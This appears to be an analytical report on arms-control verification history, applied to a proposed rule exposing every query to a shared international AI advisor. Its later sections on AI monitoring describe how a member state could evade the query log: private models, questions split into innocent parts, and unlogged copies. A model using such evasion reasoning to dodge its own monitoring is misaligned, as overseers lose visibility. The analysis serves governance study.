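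Western governments then closed the remaining channel from their side. Under a policy of "no business as usual", EU and NATO members and their partners rule out military inspections in Russia and Belarus. Refusing to treat an aggressor as a normal partner is understandable, but the West loses more by it in Belarus than in Russia, because Belarus announced in mid-2022 that it would resume Vienna Document verification. Western officers may be giving up access to a country from which Russia launched part of its invasion.

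### What remained in 2026

The Vienna Document is still formally in force. Fifty states reported on time for 2023. Rosa Hernández's source listed Armenia, Mongolia, Poland and Ukraine as late, and Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan had not reported for years. Graef, writing in March 2025, lists both Ukraine and Russia among the states that had stopped reporting. The exchange therefore continues mainly among governments that have little reason to fear one another. No state had used the procedure for unusual military activities since March 2022, despite the largest European war since 1945.

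Open Skies also lost its main purpose when Russia left. NATO members had used the treaty mainly to watch Russia, and Canada had made more than half of its flights over Russia and Belarus. The 32 remaining parties pledged to continue, but they failed to agree on flight quotas for 2022. Sweden stopped renting out its aircraft, which several parties had depended on. Belarus, which had no aircraft of its own, neither made nor accepted flights in 2022.

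Although the treaty is in poor shape, usable observation aircraft remain. Germany and Romania certified new aircraft in November 2022, with Belarusian officials present, and Graef counts at least four usable planes, including two that Russia still owns. Germany had already used its new plane outside the treaty to photograph the floods of July 2021.

Zapad 2025, an exercise that Russia and Belarus held from 12 to 16 September, showed that a government can still choose to invite observers. Belarus had first planned for about 13,000 troops on its territory, then said it would cut the number by about half and move the main manoeuvres away from its western border. Its defence ministry reported that representatives of 23 countries, including officers from the United States, Turkey and Hungary, watched on 15 September. The next day Putin said that 100,000 troops were taking part in the exercise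 as a whole.

Visitors to one Belarusian training ground could learn very little about the rest of the exercise, most of which took place in Russia or at sea. The visit was better evidence of Belarus's wish for warmer relations with the United States than of what the two armies were practising.

The OSCE's Forum for Security Co-operation, which is responsible for the Vienna Document, was still meeting in Vienna in mid-2026, with Georgia as chair. Russia had blocked the agendas of several meetings in 2023 and 2024, so they did not take place. Russia's war against Ukraine was the first subject on the agenda on 6 May, 24 June and 1 July 2026, according to the journals of the OSCE's *1135th Plenary Meeting of the Forum* (2026), *1140th Plenary Meeting of the Forum* (2026) and *1141st Plenary Meeting of the Forum* (2026). None of the three meetings lasted much more than an hour and a half. Ukraine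 and its supporters used them to put their condemnation of the war on record.

### Graef's case for transparency between adversaries

Graef thinks such measures can still be useful if governments stop expecting them to create trust. He argues that inspection became a "fair-weather instrument" after the Cold War, one that relied on the host's good faith. Between adversaries, inspections should be rigorous and help each side show what its forces can do. Letting a rival watch a full brigade exercise may reassure it that no attack is coming and also remind it that attacking would go badly.

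This would require new rules. The current ones assume an exercise in one country under one command, but NATO and Russia now both train across borders, so a large multinational exercise can fall below the thresholds in every country where it takes place. Graef would rewrite those rules and let hosts show observers live drone video, which could give them a fuller view without admitting them to sensitive sites.

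He bases his argument for military contacts on near misses. In September 2022 a Russian fighter reportedly fired two missiles at a British surveillance plane over the Black Sea. Russia blamed a malfunction, but intercepted messages suggest the pilot had misread an ambiguous order. The following March another Russian fighter struck the propeller of an American drone, which the Americans had to crash into the sea. Neither side would gain from a war that started this way, so they share an interest in preventing one even while they are enemies. Regular meetings between officers might help governments recognise an accident, though they would not stop a deliberate attack.

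Graef also proposes using Open Skies aircraft to monitor a future ceasefire in Ukraine. Neutral states such as Austria or Switzerland could fly them along the line of contact with Russian and Ukrainian officers on board. Drones could take similar pictures, but a plane can carry both sides' officers, which would make the images harder for either side to dismiss. The plan would depend on both armies letting the planes fly, and in 2014 unidentified soldiers at a Crimean checkpoint stopped an international visit.

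Most NATO and EU governments have so far refused to discuss new measures with Russia and Belarus while the fighting continues. Graef reports that they fear talks would make the invasion seem normal and weaken Ukraine. Some also want to stay free to move their own forces, and suspect that transparency would now mainly help the adversary. The record since 2021 supports their caution about promises of openness from a government that is planning an attack. It is weaker evidence against monitoring a ceasefire, because each side would already have decided to stop fighting and would need to know whether the other had stopped too.

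## What comparisons between agreements show about visibility and cheating

Most of the European record concerns one group of agreements and one main suspected violator. Other agreements have covered battleships, nuclear missiles and biological weapons, some with on-site inspectors and some with no checks at all. These cases help separate the effects of monitoring from what would have happened anyway, though not completely.

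### How strict monitoring has to be

Monitoring has to be strict enough to deter cheating, but not so revealing that the observer would gain by attacking the inspected state or arming against it. Coe and Vaynman express this transparency–security trade-off as a model of two states. One is tempted to build a new weapon in secret. The other, the observer, can attack or arm in response, or it can offer concessions in return for restraint. If the observer relies only on its own spies and satellites, a deal is possible when

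δ[λ + τ(1−λ)]S ≥ −k + δλG

The model works in periods of no fixed length. If each period is a year, the symbols have these meanings, shown with made-up values:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| δ | Value today of a benefit worth 1 next year | 0.9 |
| λ | Chance that a year of secret effort produces the weapon | 0.2 |
| k | Cost of a year's effort | 0.1 |
| τ | Chance that the observer detects a year's effort that has not yet succeeded | To be worked out |
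| S | What the two states together gain from keeping the deal, compared with its collapse | 1 |
| G | What the cheat gains by arming successfully, compared with getting caught and punished | 4 or 5 |

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. A state that cheats gives up k now for a chance, λ, of a gain worth G next year. The left-hand side is what the state can expect to lose by cheating. The observer can offer at most S as a reward for restraint, and it withdraws the reward if the weapon appears or if the effort fails and the observer detects it. The model assumes that everyone knows about the weapon once it appears, so the probability of losing the reward is λ + τ(1−λ).

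With a gain of 4, the temptation is 0.62 (−0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 × 4) and the expected loss is 0.18 + 0.72τ, so cheating is no longer worthwhile once the detection rate reaches about 61%. With a gain of 5, the temptation rises to 0.80 and the observer needs a detection rate of about 86%. A faster programme has a similar effect. If the gain is 4 but the yearly chance of success is 25% instead of 20%, the observer needs a detection rate of about 85%.

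If spies and satellites would detect only 40% of cheating, neither deal could work unless the inspected state let inspectors in. Much the same test applies to a deal with inspectors, though their presence can also change S and G, which this example holds fixed. But inspectors looking for one weapon also see other things, such as how well a base is defended. If the observer learns enough, it would do better to attack or start arming than to keep the deal.

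If the inspected state can safely allow only enough access for 70% detection, the first deal is possible, with monitoring between 61% and 70%. The second deal is impossible even if neither state wants a war, because 70% detection is too low to deter cheating on it. Both states would have been better off with the second deal.

Coe and Vaynman conclude that the temptation to cheat never rules out a deal by itself, because if inspections revealed only cheating, states could always make them strict enough to deter it. This assumes that a state can't arm much before the observer reacts. In the example, a gain above about 5.6 would make cheating worthwhile even if detection were certain, because the cheat has a one-in-five chance of finishing within the year.

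### Iraq, the interwar powers and the superpowers

Coe and Vaynman test the model on three sets of negotiations, which they chose for their variety. The arms races involved account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries.

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States wanted proof that Saddam Hussein had given up nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. Yet it kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at presidential palaces and at the Special Security Office, which was responsible for both hiding the weapons programmes and protecting Saddam. An inspector who learned enough to rule out hidden weapons would also have learned how to get past his security.

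Saddam's fear was reasonable, because the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. On captured recordings, he and his officials discuss whether accepting the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. American officials mostly took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, much as Western governments had misread Khrushchev's refusal of aerial photography.

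The recordings are strong evidence for the trade-off because they show what Iraqi leaders said in private. Coe and Vaynman also argue that without the trade-off, Iraq would have accepted full inspections and there would have been no war in 2003. The claim about the war is harder to believe, because the US government had other reasons for wanting Saddam gone.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships in the treaties of Washington (1922) and London (1930) but never agreed to limit armies or air forces. Battleships could be detected without inspectors because they took years to build, usually in the open. The British Admiralty expected to hear of any new one "from one source or another". Small excesses in tonnage might escape notice, but the Admiralty did not think they mattered.

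Aircraft were different because a factory making airliners could soon make bombers. Allied supervisors had managed to check Germany's compliance with the Treaty of Versailles, so the powers knew that close inspection could work. France wanted such inspection, but Britain refused to accept it at home. In 1932 the Admiralty warned that some British stocks of war material had fallen to a "dangerously low level", which was tolerable only while other countries did not know. British ministers were especially worried about what France would see, because France relied on a British promise to help defend it against Germany. Inspection can therefore make a state's friends lose confidence in it, as well as help its enemies.

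The superpowers saw the same difficulty early. In a 1951 estimate, quoted in Coe and Vaynman's appendix, the CIA observed that more thorough inspections would leave the Soviet Union less able to hide things but would also expose more American secrets. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on the numbers of missiles and bombers, verified by inspectors. Moscow refused the inspectors, and American officials privately decided that they did not want Soviet inspectors in their own factories either. In 1972 the two governments signed SALT I, which limited missile launchers without using inspectors.

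Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, put more weight on missiles becoming easier to distinguish from space rockets. In the early 1960s the Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the military, so a photograph of a rocket on its pad did not show what the rocket was for. By the end of the decade the missiles were going into underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known centres. Both explanations are probably partly right, because even a good satellite could count silos only after the Soviet Union had built them.

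The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles (the INF treaty) needed inspectors because satellites could lose track of the missiles' mobile launchers. The United States at first demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it could not accept them at its own sites. It later proposed stationing inspectors at just one missile factory on each side. The Soviet factory made a banned missile and a permitted one that looked much like it, so the Americans devised a sensor that could tell the two apart without revealing the permitted missile's design. Soviet leaders had concluded that their army's secrecy mostly protected waste and incompetence.

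The INF case fits the model well, but it is hard to separate how dangerous inspections were from how much leaders wanted a deal. Gorbachev wanted one, and a leader in his position has a strong reason to judge the risks small. The British and Iraqi cases are more convincing because documents from before the talks failed already record the fear of inspections.

### Technologies that inspectors can and cannot police

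Vaynman and Volpe extend the argument to 24 military technologies. They ask how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, which determines how closely inspectors have to look. They also ask how widely armed forces and businesses use it, which affects how many unrelated secrets inspectors would see.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognise** | Few obstacles: long-range missiles since 1970 | States limit what inspectors see or rely on their own intelligence: warships, aircraft, armoured vehicles |
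| **Military use hard to recognise** | States accept close inspection: nuclear fuel production | "Dead zone": cyber weapons, drones, biotechnology since 1953, space technology since 1970 |

Nuclear plants are hard to judge from outside because the same equipment can make fuel for a power station or a bomb. But they are usually isolated from other military activity, so an inspector who visits one learns little about the country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets from their nuclear plants, but they still saw an advantage in letting Moscow confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb.

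Both problems arose together when the United States and the Soviet Union tried and failed to ban anti-satellite weapons in three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989. A spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to put the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that no one could verify a complete ban. Closer inspection might have helped, but the administration thought the information disclosed could create "an unacceptable risk".

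States failed to agree on limits for any technology in the dead zone except biotechnology, and nobody could verify that agreement. The pattern is striking, but it rests on only five technologies, including the motor vehicle. Vaynman and Volpe also judged each technology's characteristics knowing how the negotiations had turned out, though they used written criteria to limit the bias. Technologies that are hard to inspect may also be ones that states particularly want to keep, which could itself explain some of the failures.

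### When rivals sign, and what they learn

The model does not predict when two suspicious governments will start negotiating. In the book *Enemies in Agreement* (February 2026), Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713 and argues that political upheaval inside a rival state makes them more likely. A government that is 90% sure its rival would cheat has little reason to bargain. A new leader or unrest in the rival state may reduce that confidence to around 50%. A deal is then worth trying, but only with strict monitoring in case the rival cheats after all. Vaynman calls this path "risking".

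The other path, "hedging", starts with two governments that trust each other and have restrained themselves informally. When they become less sure of each other, they write the arrangement down and add light reporting. On this account, the strictness of monitoring depends on what each side believed before the upheaval. Strict inspections often indicate that an agreement's members expected cheating, so any violations may have more to do with the members than with the inspections.

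Darilek's history links transparency agreements to political thaws, but Vaynman argues that governments can sign before they know whether a thaw is real. Her opening example is the INF talks. In late 1986, Soviet officials were discussing President Reagan's weakness at home after the Iran–Contra scandal. The following September, Reagan's advisers argued in a Miami hotel over whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate. The two sides signed three months later.

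Once an agreement exists, openness can work in ways its supporters do not expect. *Promoting Peace with Information* (Lindley 2006) studies four United Nations peacekeeping missions and the Concert of Europe, a system of meetings between the great powers after 1814. In January 1815 Austria, Britain and France signed a secret treaty against Russia and Prussia, which were claiming Poland and Saxony. Britain's foreign secretary revealed the treaty to the Tsar the next day, and Russia made Prussia back down. The disclosure helped because it was a threat, not because it reassured anyone.

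Peacekeepers on the Golan Heights, who checked limits on Israeli and Syrian forces, had less effect. Lindley finds that they lacked the staff and equipment to monitor the agreement properly, and that the two armies already knew so much about each other that inspections added little. In UN-supervised elections, by contrast, he finds that disclosure reduced fraud and dirty tricks during the campaign. This is some of the most direct evidence that exposure can restrain people, though local parties facing the United Nations had less power to ignore it than Russia had in 2022. Lindley expects outside monitoring to help most where states have weak intelligence services, which was also why smaller countries valued Open Skies.

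### New START, with and without inspectors

New START, which Biden extended in 2021, is among the best-monitored agreements between hostile states. It limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit. Each could deploy no more than 700 missiles and heavy bombers. The treaty also provided for two data exchanges and 18 inspections a year, as well as notices of missile launches, as Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?* reports. buzb.uz's *New START expires* gives totals of more than 300 inspections and 25,000 notices over ten years.

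New START inspectors mainly checked how many warheads each missile carried. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains that each government gave the other a list of the number on every missile. Inspectors could then choose one missile at short notice and count its warheads. The host could cover the warheads to hide their design as long as inspectors could still count them, so inspections revealed little beyond the number.

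Like visits under the Vienna Document, a few checks could easily miss a small violation, such as five extra warheads, but one that size would hardly have changed the balance between the two countries. A large violation was much harder to hide. To exceed the limit by 10%, Russia would have had to deploy 155 extra warheads. If it had 500 missiles and added one undeclared warhead to each of 155, five random checks would have had about an 84% chance of reaching at least one of the altered missiles.

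The two countries agreed to stop inspections in 2020 because of Covid-19, and inspections did not resume. On 21 February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START. TASS presents this as a response to American demands to inspect Russian sites when Russia could not inspect American ones. But according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*, Putin's terms for returning were that Washington end its support for Ukraine and bring Britain and France into arms control talks. The data exchanges ended, but Russia promised to respect the treaty's limits, and both countries continued to announce missile launches and major exercises.

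In January 2025 the State Department said that Russia had probably been close to the warhead limit for much of 2024 and might have exceeded it by a small number. That September Russia offered to observe the limits for another year without verification. President Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* reports that he apparently gave no formal answer before the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

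American officials believe that both countries stayed within the limits while inspections continued. Russia then seems to have stayed close to them for several years without inspectors, so fear of inspection can't have been its only reason for restraint. It also had to consider that the United States could respond by adding warheads of its own. The clearest effect of losing inspections was that Washington knew less. By 2025 it could say only that Russia might have gone slightly over the limit, whereas inspectors had once been able to check by counting.

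### The Soviet biological programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. Its members later agreed to exchange yearly declarations about relevant laboratories and activities, but nobody had the right to check them. The Soviet Union joined the convention and secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme.

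According to a history of that programme by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, which Coe and Vaynman cite, the United States remained unsure throughout the 1990s whether the whole programme had ended. It had learned how badly the convention had failed, but it still opposed stronger monitoring in 1991, mainly to protect the biodefence work in its own laboratories.

Biology is difficult to inspect, as Vaynman and Volpe explain, because some agents are microscopic and have peaceful uses, and many industries use similar techniques. In the formula, the observer's detection rate is low, and the rate a state can safely allow may be low as well. The convention's members avoided this problem by signing without verification. The Soviet programme shows how little a declaration means when a government can list some laboratories and omit others without risking a visit.

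### States with little to hide

The difference in cheating between New START and the Biological Weapons Convention may not be due to inspectors, because states choose which agreements to join, and those with little to hide are more likely to accept inspection. Suppose ten states have secret weapons programmes and ten do not. Nine of the honest states join a treaty, along with two of the others. Then 18% of members (2 of 11) have secret programmes, compared with 89% of non-members (8 of 9), even though the treaty has not changed any state's behaviour.

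States also choose which agreements to join, and strict inspections tend to keep out those that plan to cheat. Moscow could sign the biological convention with little risk to its programme because the convention had no inspections, and it would probably have refused a version with New START's inspections. The contrast between the two agreements therefore partly reflects what Moscow was willing to have inspected.

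Undetected cheating distorts the comparison in a different way. For years, a count of proven violations would have made the biological convention look better than the treaty on conventional forces in Europe, whose inspectors and data exchanges kept producing disputes. Better monitoring detects more violations, so many complaints can indicate that an agreement is working.

Comparing one country's behaviour under different rules avoids some of these problems. Under the conventional forces treaty, Russia destroyed weapons on time where inspectors were watching and fell years behind where they were not. Vaynman and Volpe note that INF inspections ended after a set period, and the Russian violation that led the United States to leave that treaty came later. The biological programme never faced routine inspections. The known serious violations therefore happened mostly where inspectors had no access.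 Undetected cases probably don't explain this pattern, because inspectors make cheating easier to find.

This is the best comparative evidence that inspection restrains cheating, but it is not conclusive. Moscow may have accepted inspectors only for weapons it was ready to give up. Its government and its relations with Washington also changed between the 1980s and the 2010s, so the inspectors' departure is far from the only difference between the two periods in the INF comparison.

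### The case that agreements do not restrain cheats

Sceptics think this attention to monitoring is misplaced. Dodge (2026) argues in *Enduring Arms Control Myths* that the United States follows its agreements strictly while hostile states ignore them whenever they become inconvenient. She thinks governments arm to achieve political goals, which signing a treaty does not change. Keith Payne, who wrote the foreword, adds that Washington is reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiations. If Dodge and Payne are right, agreements mainly restrain the states that least need restraint.

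SALT I limited launchers, which satellites could count, but Moscow could legally put more warheads on permitted missiles. Dodge points out that the Soviet Union greatly increased the number and power of its nuclear warheads after signing the treaty. That the buildup shifted to warheads, which the treaty did not limit, suggests that the launcher limit had some force, although it did not reduce the number of warheads.

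In *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, Egel and Vaynman (2021) accept that states cheat but argue that this does not make agreements worthless. The Soviet Union broke the 1972 treaty on missile defences by building a large radar at Krasnoyarsk, and it encrypted missile test data that it was supposed to share under SALT II. The two superpowers still went on to negotiate the INF treaty and START I, the first treaty to reduce their long-range nuclear arsenals. These examples show that cooperation can continue after cheating, but not that agreements prevent cheating. Egel and Vaynman also reject the claim that states only agree to do what they would do anyway.

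Iraq is a harder case for the sceptics. Few governments have been more willing to cheat, and Saddam hoped to restart his weapons programmes. Yet he suspended them while inspectors were in the country and sanctions were hurting it. A sceptic could fairly reply that he was coerced after losing a war, and that a voluntary agreement between equals would involve no such coercion.

Payne's complaint about unpunished violations is the most damaging to Coe and Vaynman's model, which assumes that the observer will act on what it finds. In the worked example with a gain of 4, deterring cheating required a 61% chance of detection followed by punishment. If a state expects half of all detected violations to go unpunished, even perfect monitoring produces only a 50% chance of punishment, and cheating is still worthwhile. A state that hid an exercise from its neighbours under the Vienna Document risked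 little more than criticism at the OSCE, so better detection alone would probably not have deterred it.

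## Making every query to a shared AI advisor visible to all members

Researchers who want to apply arms control to AI have mostly focused on monitoring computer chips. Training a leading AI system takes thousands of specialised chips running for months in buildings that use a lot of power, so outsiders have some chance of noticing it. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, examine how two governments could locate each other's chips, check that nobody was using them for a forbidden training run, and confirm that the model a rival offered for testing was the one it used. They think inspectors could start counting chips as soon as governments let them into the data centres, but that most of the other methods would need years of development.

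Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent checks: security features inside the chips, taps on the connections between them, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They expect states could get round the technical checks until research has advanced much further. They also want the checks to be confidential, so that a monitor learns whether a state followed the rule without obtaining its models, data or code.

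In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) use Coe and Vaynman's transparency–security trade-off to ask which kinds of AI states could agree to control. They are hopeful about stopping the development of superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks), because such a project would look different from civilian work and governments could keep it separate from their other military computing. They think controls on AI in general are unlikely to succeed, because its military and civilian uses are almost impossible to tell apart and both will be widespread. A shared advisor that answers questions on any subject has the same two problems, which put it in what Vaynman and Volpe call the dead zone.

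Daley argues that attempts to fix the trade-off can make it worse. A state that fears espionage restricts what monitors may collect, which leaves the other side less sure that it is complying. The other side's politicians then demand more access, and the fear of espionage grows. Daley wants monitoring that reveals whether a state kept to the rule without exposing its secrets. The inspected state should also be able to check what the monitors collected and kept. He calls this property filterability and admits that nobody knows whether it can be achieved against a hostile government.

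Governments have agreed to much less than making every query visible. In September 2026 the United States and China decided to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for serious incidents. It was unclear what would count as an incident or what each side would tell the other (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). That November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the talks should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Even the Helsinki Final Act of 1975 was more specific, because it set the number of troops above which a state had to give notice.

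This work mainly concerns training runs, computing power and accidents. None of it tests a rule that lets members see one another's questions. Applying it to the visible-query rule is therefore an inference, as is applying the military record.

### How the rule might work

The closest published plan for a jointly controlled system is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The plan copies Intelsat, an international satellite organisation. The United States would have 52% of the votes and half the data centres. Each founding member would hold part of the encrypted model, and two-thirds of them would have to agree before anyone could unlock it. The draft treaty details who controls the system but has no rule about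 who may read members' questions.

To make every query visible, the members would first have to decide who could ask. Each government could register the ministries, laboratories and companies allowed to use the advisor, and take responsibility for every question they ask. Much of the technology already exists. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, finds that the big commercial providers identify their account holders, trace their requests and measure the computing each answer uses.

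The log would need to contain the question, any attached documents, the full answer and any searches or calculations the system ran. Without the attachments, members couldn't interpret a question like "What is wrong with this design?" It would also be useful to record the amount of computing used, since a one-line question that took six hours to answer would deserve closer inspection. Commercial logs tend to be kept only briefly. According to Ansari, OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default. A secret weapons programme can take ten years, so the members would have to keep their logs almost indefinitely.

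Members would have to decide when the others could read each query. If they saw it before the advisor answered, they could object to a dangerous question, but any member could then delay another's work. Waiting a month to release queries would protect a government asking for help in a crisis, but would give every other asker a month's head start. Releasing the answer to everyone at the same time fits the purpose of the rule best.

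Each member's own analysts would then interpret the log, as Open Skies parties did with their photographs. A worried member could demand an explanation within 48 hours, as under the Vienna Document. Disagreements about a query's purpose would be harder to settle, though, because nobody can measure purpose. If two inspectors disagree about how many warheads a missile carries, they can count again. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) observe in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that arms control has relied on physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards, and that AI has no equivalent.

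Someone also has to check that the log is complete, because the country hosting a data centre might secretly run a copy of the advisor that keeps no log. Scher and Thiergart say it is difficult to monitor every use of a deployed model. They suggest making security strong enough to stop the model leaving the data centre and closely monitoring the centre itself. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a device that would tap a cluster's network traffic so that rival parties could check it later. Members could compare the traffic with the log to look for missing exchanges.

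This might catch a careless host. Ansari rates twenty ways of governing AI in use and finds that commercial technology supports fifteen of them, but considers none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the system itself. The United States would therefore be the hardest member to check under Forethought's plan.

### A complete record of one place

The visible-query rule borrows something from both of the main European transparency agreements, but it differs from them in who decides what others see.

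| | Open Skies | Vienna Document | Visible-query rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Completeness** | A sample of places, chosen by the observer | Listed units and larger exercises | Every question put to the shared advisor |
| **Notice** | 72 hours before arrival | 42 days before a large exercise | None; others see the question with its answer |
| **Sharing** | The host got a copy and other parties could buy one | Reports went to every state | All members read the same log |
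| **Thresholds** | Photographs no sharper than 30 cm | 9,000 troops for notice, 13,000 for observers | None, unless members agree on exemptions |
| **Refusal** | Allowed only on narrow grounds, though Russia refused some flights | Allowed once a state had used up its quota, or for force majeure | A member cannot withdraw a question, but it need not ask |

The log would contain everything a member asked the advisor, while an Open Skies flight could only sample a country. But Open Skies let the observing state choose where to look, whereas under the visible-query rule the observed state would control what others see by deciding what to ask and where to ask it. Iraq had similar control when it chose which buildings to declare to the IAEA.

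The log would expose plans and worries as well as activities. Open Skies parties could find out which bases Sweden had photographed, but they had to guess why. If Sweden asked the advisor how long its ports could operate after a blockade cut off their fuel, every member would learn that Sweden feared a blockade and might learn how much fuel it had. The British Admiralty feared this kind of exposure in 1932, when its stocks were low.

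### Fifty questions

Suppose a member needs answers to 50 questions to pursue a hidden weapons project for a year, and each question on the log has an independent 5% chance that another member will recognise its purpose. The chance that all 50 go unrecognised is 0.95 to the power of 50, or about 8%, so the chance of detection is about 92%. In the example based on Coe and Vaynman's model, a 61% chance of detection was enough to deter cheating.

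If the member puts 40 of its questions to a private AI system, only ten reach the log, and the chance of detection falls to about 40%. The table shows some variations.

| What the member does | Questions on the log | Chance of recognising each | Chance of detecting the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks everything openly | 50 | 5% | 92% |
| Moves 31 questions to a private system | 19 | 5% | 62% |
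| Moves 40 questions to a private system | 10 | 5% | 40% |
| Splits every question into four | 200 | 1% | 87% |
| Splits every question into four very innocent parts | 200 | 0.2% | 33% |

At a 5% chance of recognition, the rule deters the project only if at least 19 of the 50 questions reach the log. A cheat can therefore get around the rule by hiding 32 questions, a little under two-thirds of the total.

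The 92% is probably too high, because real questions are not independent. Analysts who miss the point of one will tend to miss it in others like it. Recognizing a suspicious question also doesn't prove that a hidden project exists. If the members together ask 100,000 innocent questions a year and analysts wrongly suspect one in a thousand, they will raise 100 false alarms, while the hidden project will add two or three real ones. An accused government could truthfully say that nearly all such accusations are wrong.

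Detection deters cheating only if it leads to punishment. If members act on only half of the cheating they recognise, a 92% chance of detection becomes a 46% chance of punishment, which is too low to deter. Members could suspend a cheat's access to the advisor, which is an advantage this rule has over the Vienna Document. Suspension would hurt a government with no comparable system of its own, but not one that had already moved most of its questions to a private system.

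As the IAEA did after Iraq, the members would need a way to find undeclared private AI systems. The chip monitoring that Baker and colleagues describe is the obvious candidate. But it would bring back the trade-off the log was supposed to avoid, because inspectors looking for a private advisor would have to enter data centres that also do military and commercial work.

They might not find it even then. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) notes that studies of AI agreements have not worked out how little computing a violation must need before enforcement becomes impossible. Answering 40 questions takes far less computing than training a leading model. Ansari adds that developers can now compress some capable models to run on consumer hardware. A member could train or buy a model before joining, keep it in an ordinary office and use it for questions it didn't want others to see.

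### Harmless-looking parts

A member could also leave its questions on the log but make them look innocent. To build a better missile guidance system, it could have an agricultural institute ask about steering drones in high wind, a shipping company about navigation without satellites and a university about vibration in small sensors. This would resemble dividing a large exercise among several commanders under the Vienna Document.

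Splitting a question into parts makes each part harder to recognise, but it also adds entries to the log, which limits the benefit to a cheat. In the table, dividing every question into four and cutting the chance of recognising each from 5% to 1% barely reduces the chance of detection. Splitting helps much only if the chance of recognising each question falls faster than the number of questions rises. This might be easy to achieve for a project made up of ordinary engineering problems, but very hard for one that needs the same rare material in every step.

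The military record suggests combining a member's questions instead of copying the Vienna Document's single-command wording. The rule for the advisor could treat all of them as one record, whichever ministry or company asked them, and let other members look for patterns across it. This would make it harder to hide a project by splitting the questions among different askers, but it would also let rivals assemble a detailed picture of a member's economy and armed forces from questions that had nothing to do with weapons. Honest members would be exposed in this way every day, while a cheating member could still have a friendly government ask some of its questions.

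### Showing less of each question

Past agreements reduced collateral disclosure by limiting what observers could see. Open Skies capped the resolution of photographs, and New START let hosts cover their warheads. Members sharing an AI advisor could do the same by publishing only each question's subject, who asked it and how much computing it used.

But a covered warhead is still recognisable as a warhead, whereas a log entry reading "materials science, two hours of computing" could describe civilian or weapons work. In the example with all 50 questions on the log, the rule would still deter the project if the chance of recognising each question fell from 5% to about 1.9%, but no lower. At 1.5%, the chance of detecting the project would be 53%, which is too low to deter it. The members could therefore hide some detail, provided that most of the clues to a question's purpose remained visible.

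Cryptography might eventually allow a finer separation. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else, which is close to what Daley means by filterability. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) explores whether people could check an AI's output in this way. In one of its examples, a company wants evidence that an AI-designed drug has the properties its owner claims, but somebody still has to test the molecule in a laboratory. Similarly, somebody would still have to judge what a government intends by a suspicious question, and a proof cannot make that judgement.

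Most of this work, including that of Daley and of Baker and colleagues, is about proving compliance while revealing as little as possible. The visible-query rule instead reveals every query to all members and leaves them to work out what it means. This is simpler to operate, and a small state with few cryptographers could understand the evidence for itself. The rule also forces a government to consider its rivals every time it asks for advice.

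Governments would probably ask the advisor less if every member could see their queries. A defence ministry might stop asking about its weakest points, where it most needs advice. Neither Open Skies nor the Vienna Document had quite this effect, because an army still had to train even if foreigners might watch, whereas a ministry can choose not to consult the advisor.

### When the answer is the danger

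On 5 December 2026 the American AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In the joint statement published by Anthropic (2026), they said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. They had told the US government first, and they restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. They also brought forward their own move to the newer standards, from several years away to the first half of 2027.

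If a member asked a shared advisor to look for flaws in the encryption it used, which would be a responsible thing to do, every other member could read the answer in the log. They would all learn how to start attacking systems that they and the rest of the world were still using. Open Skies never created this problem because its photographs showed members each other's weapons without giving them those weapons.

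Anthropic had published its findings in July, when the danger was smaller. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected a system in use, so nobody could exploit the methods when the company disclosed them. It withheld another method because somebody might exploit it. Members could not make that judgement about their own findings if every query were visible to all of them.

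Members could put dangerous answers under embargo. The log would show immediately that someone had asked about encryption, but the answer would stay sealed until everyone had replaced the vulnerable systems. The asker would already have read the answer, though, so for months it would have the private advantage that the rule is meant to prevent, much as the US government learned of the weaknesses before other governments did.

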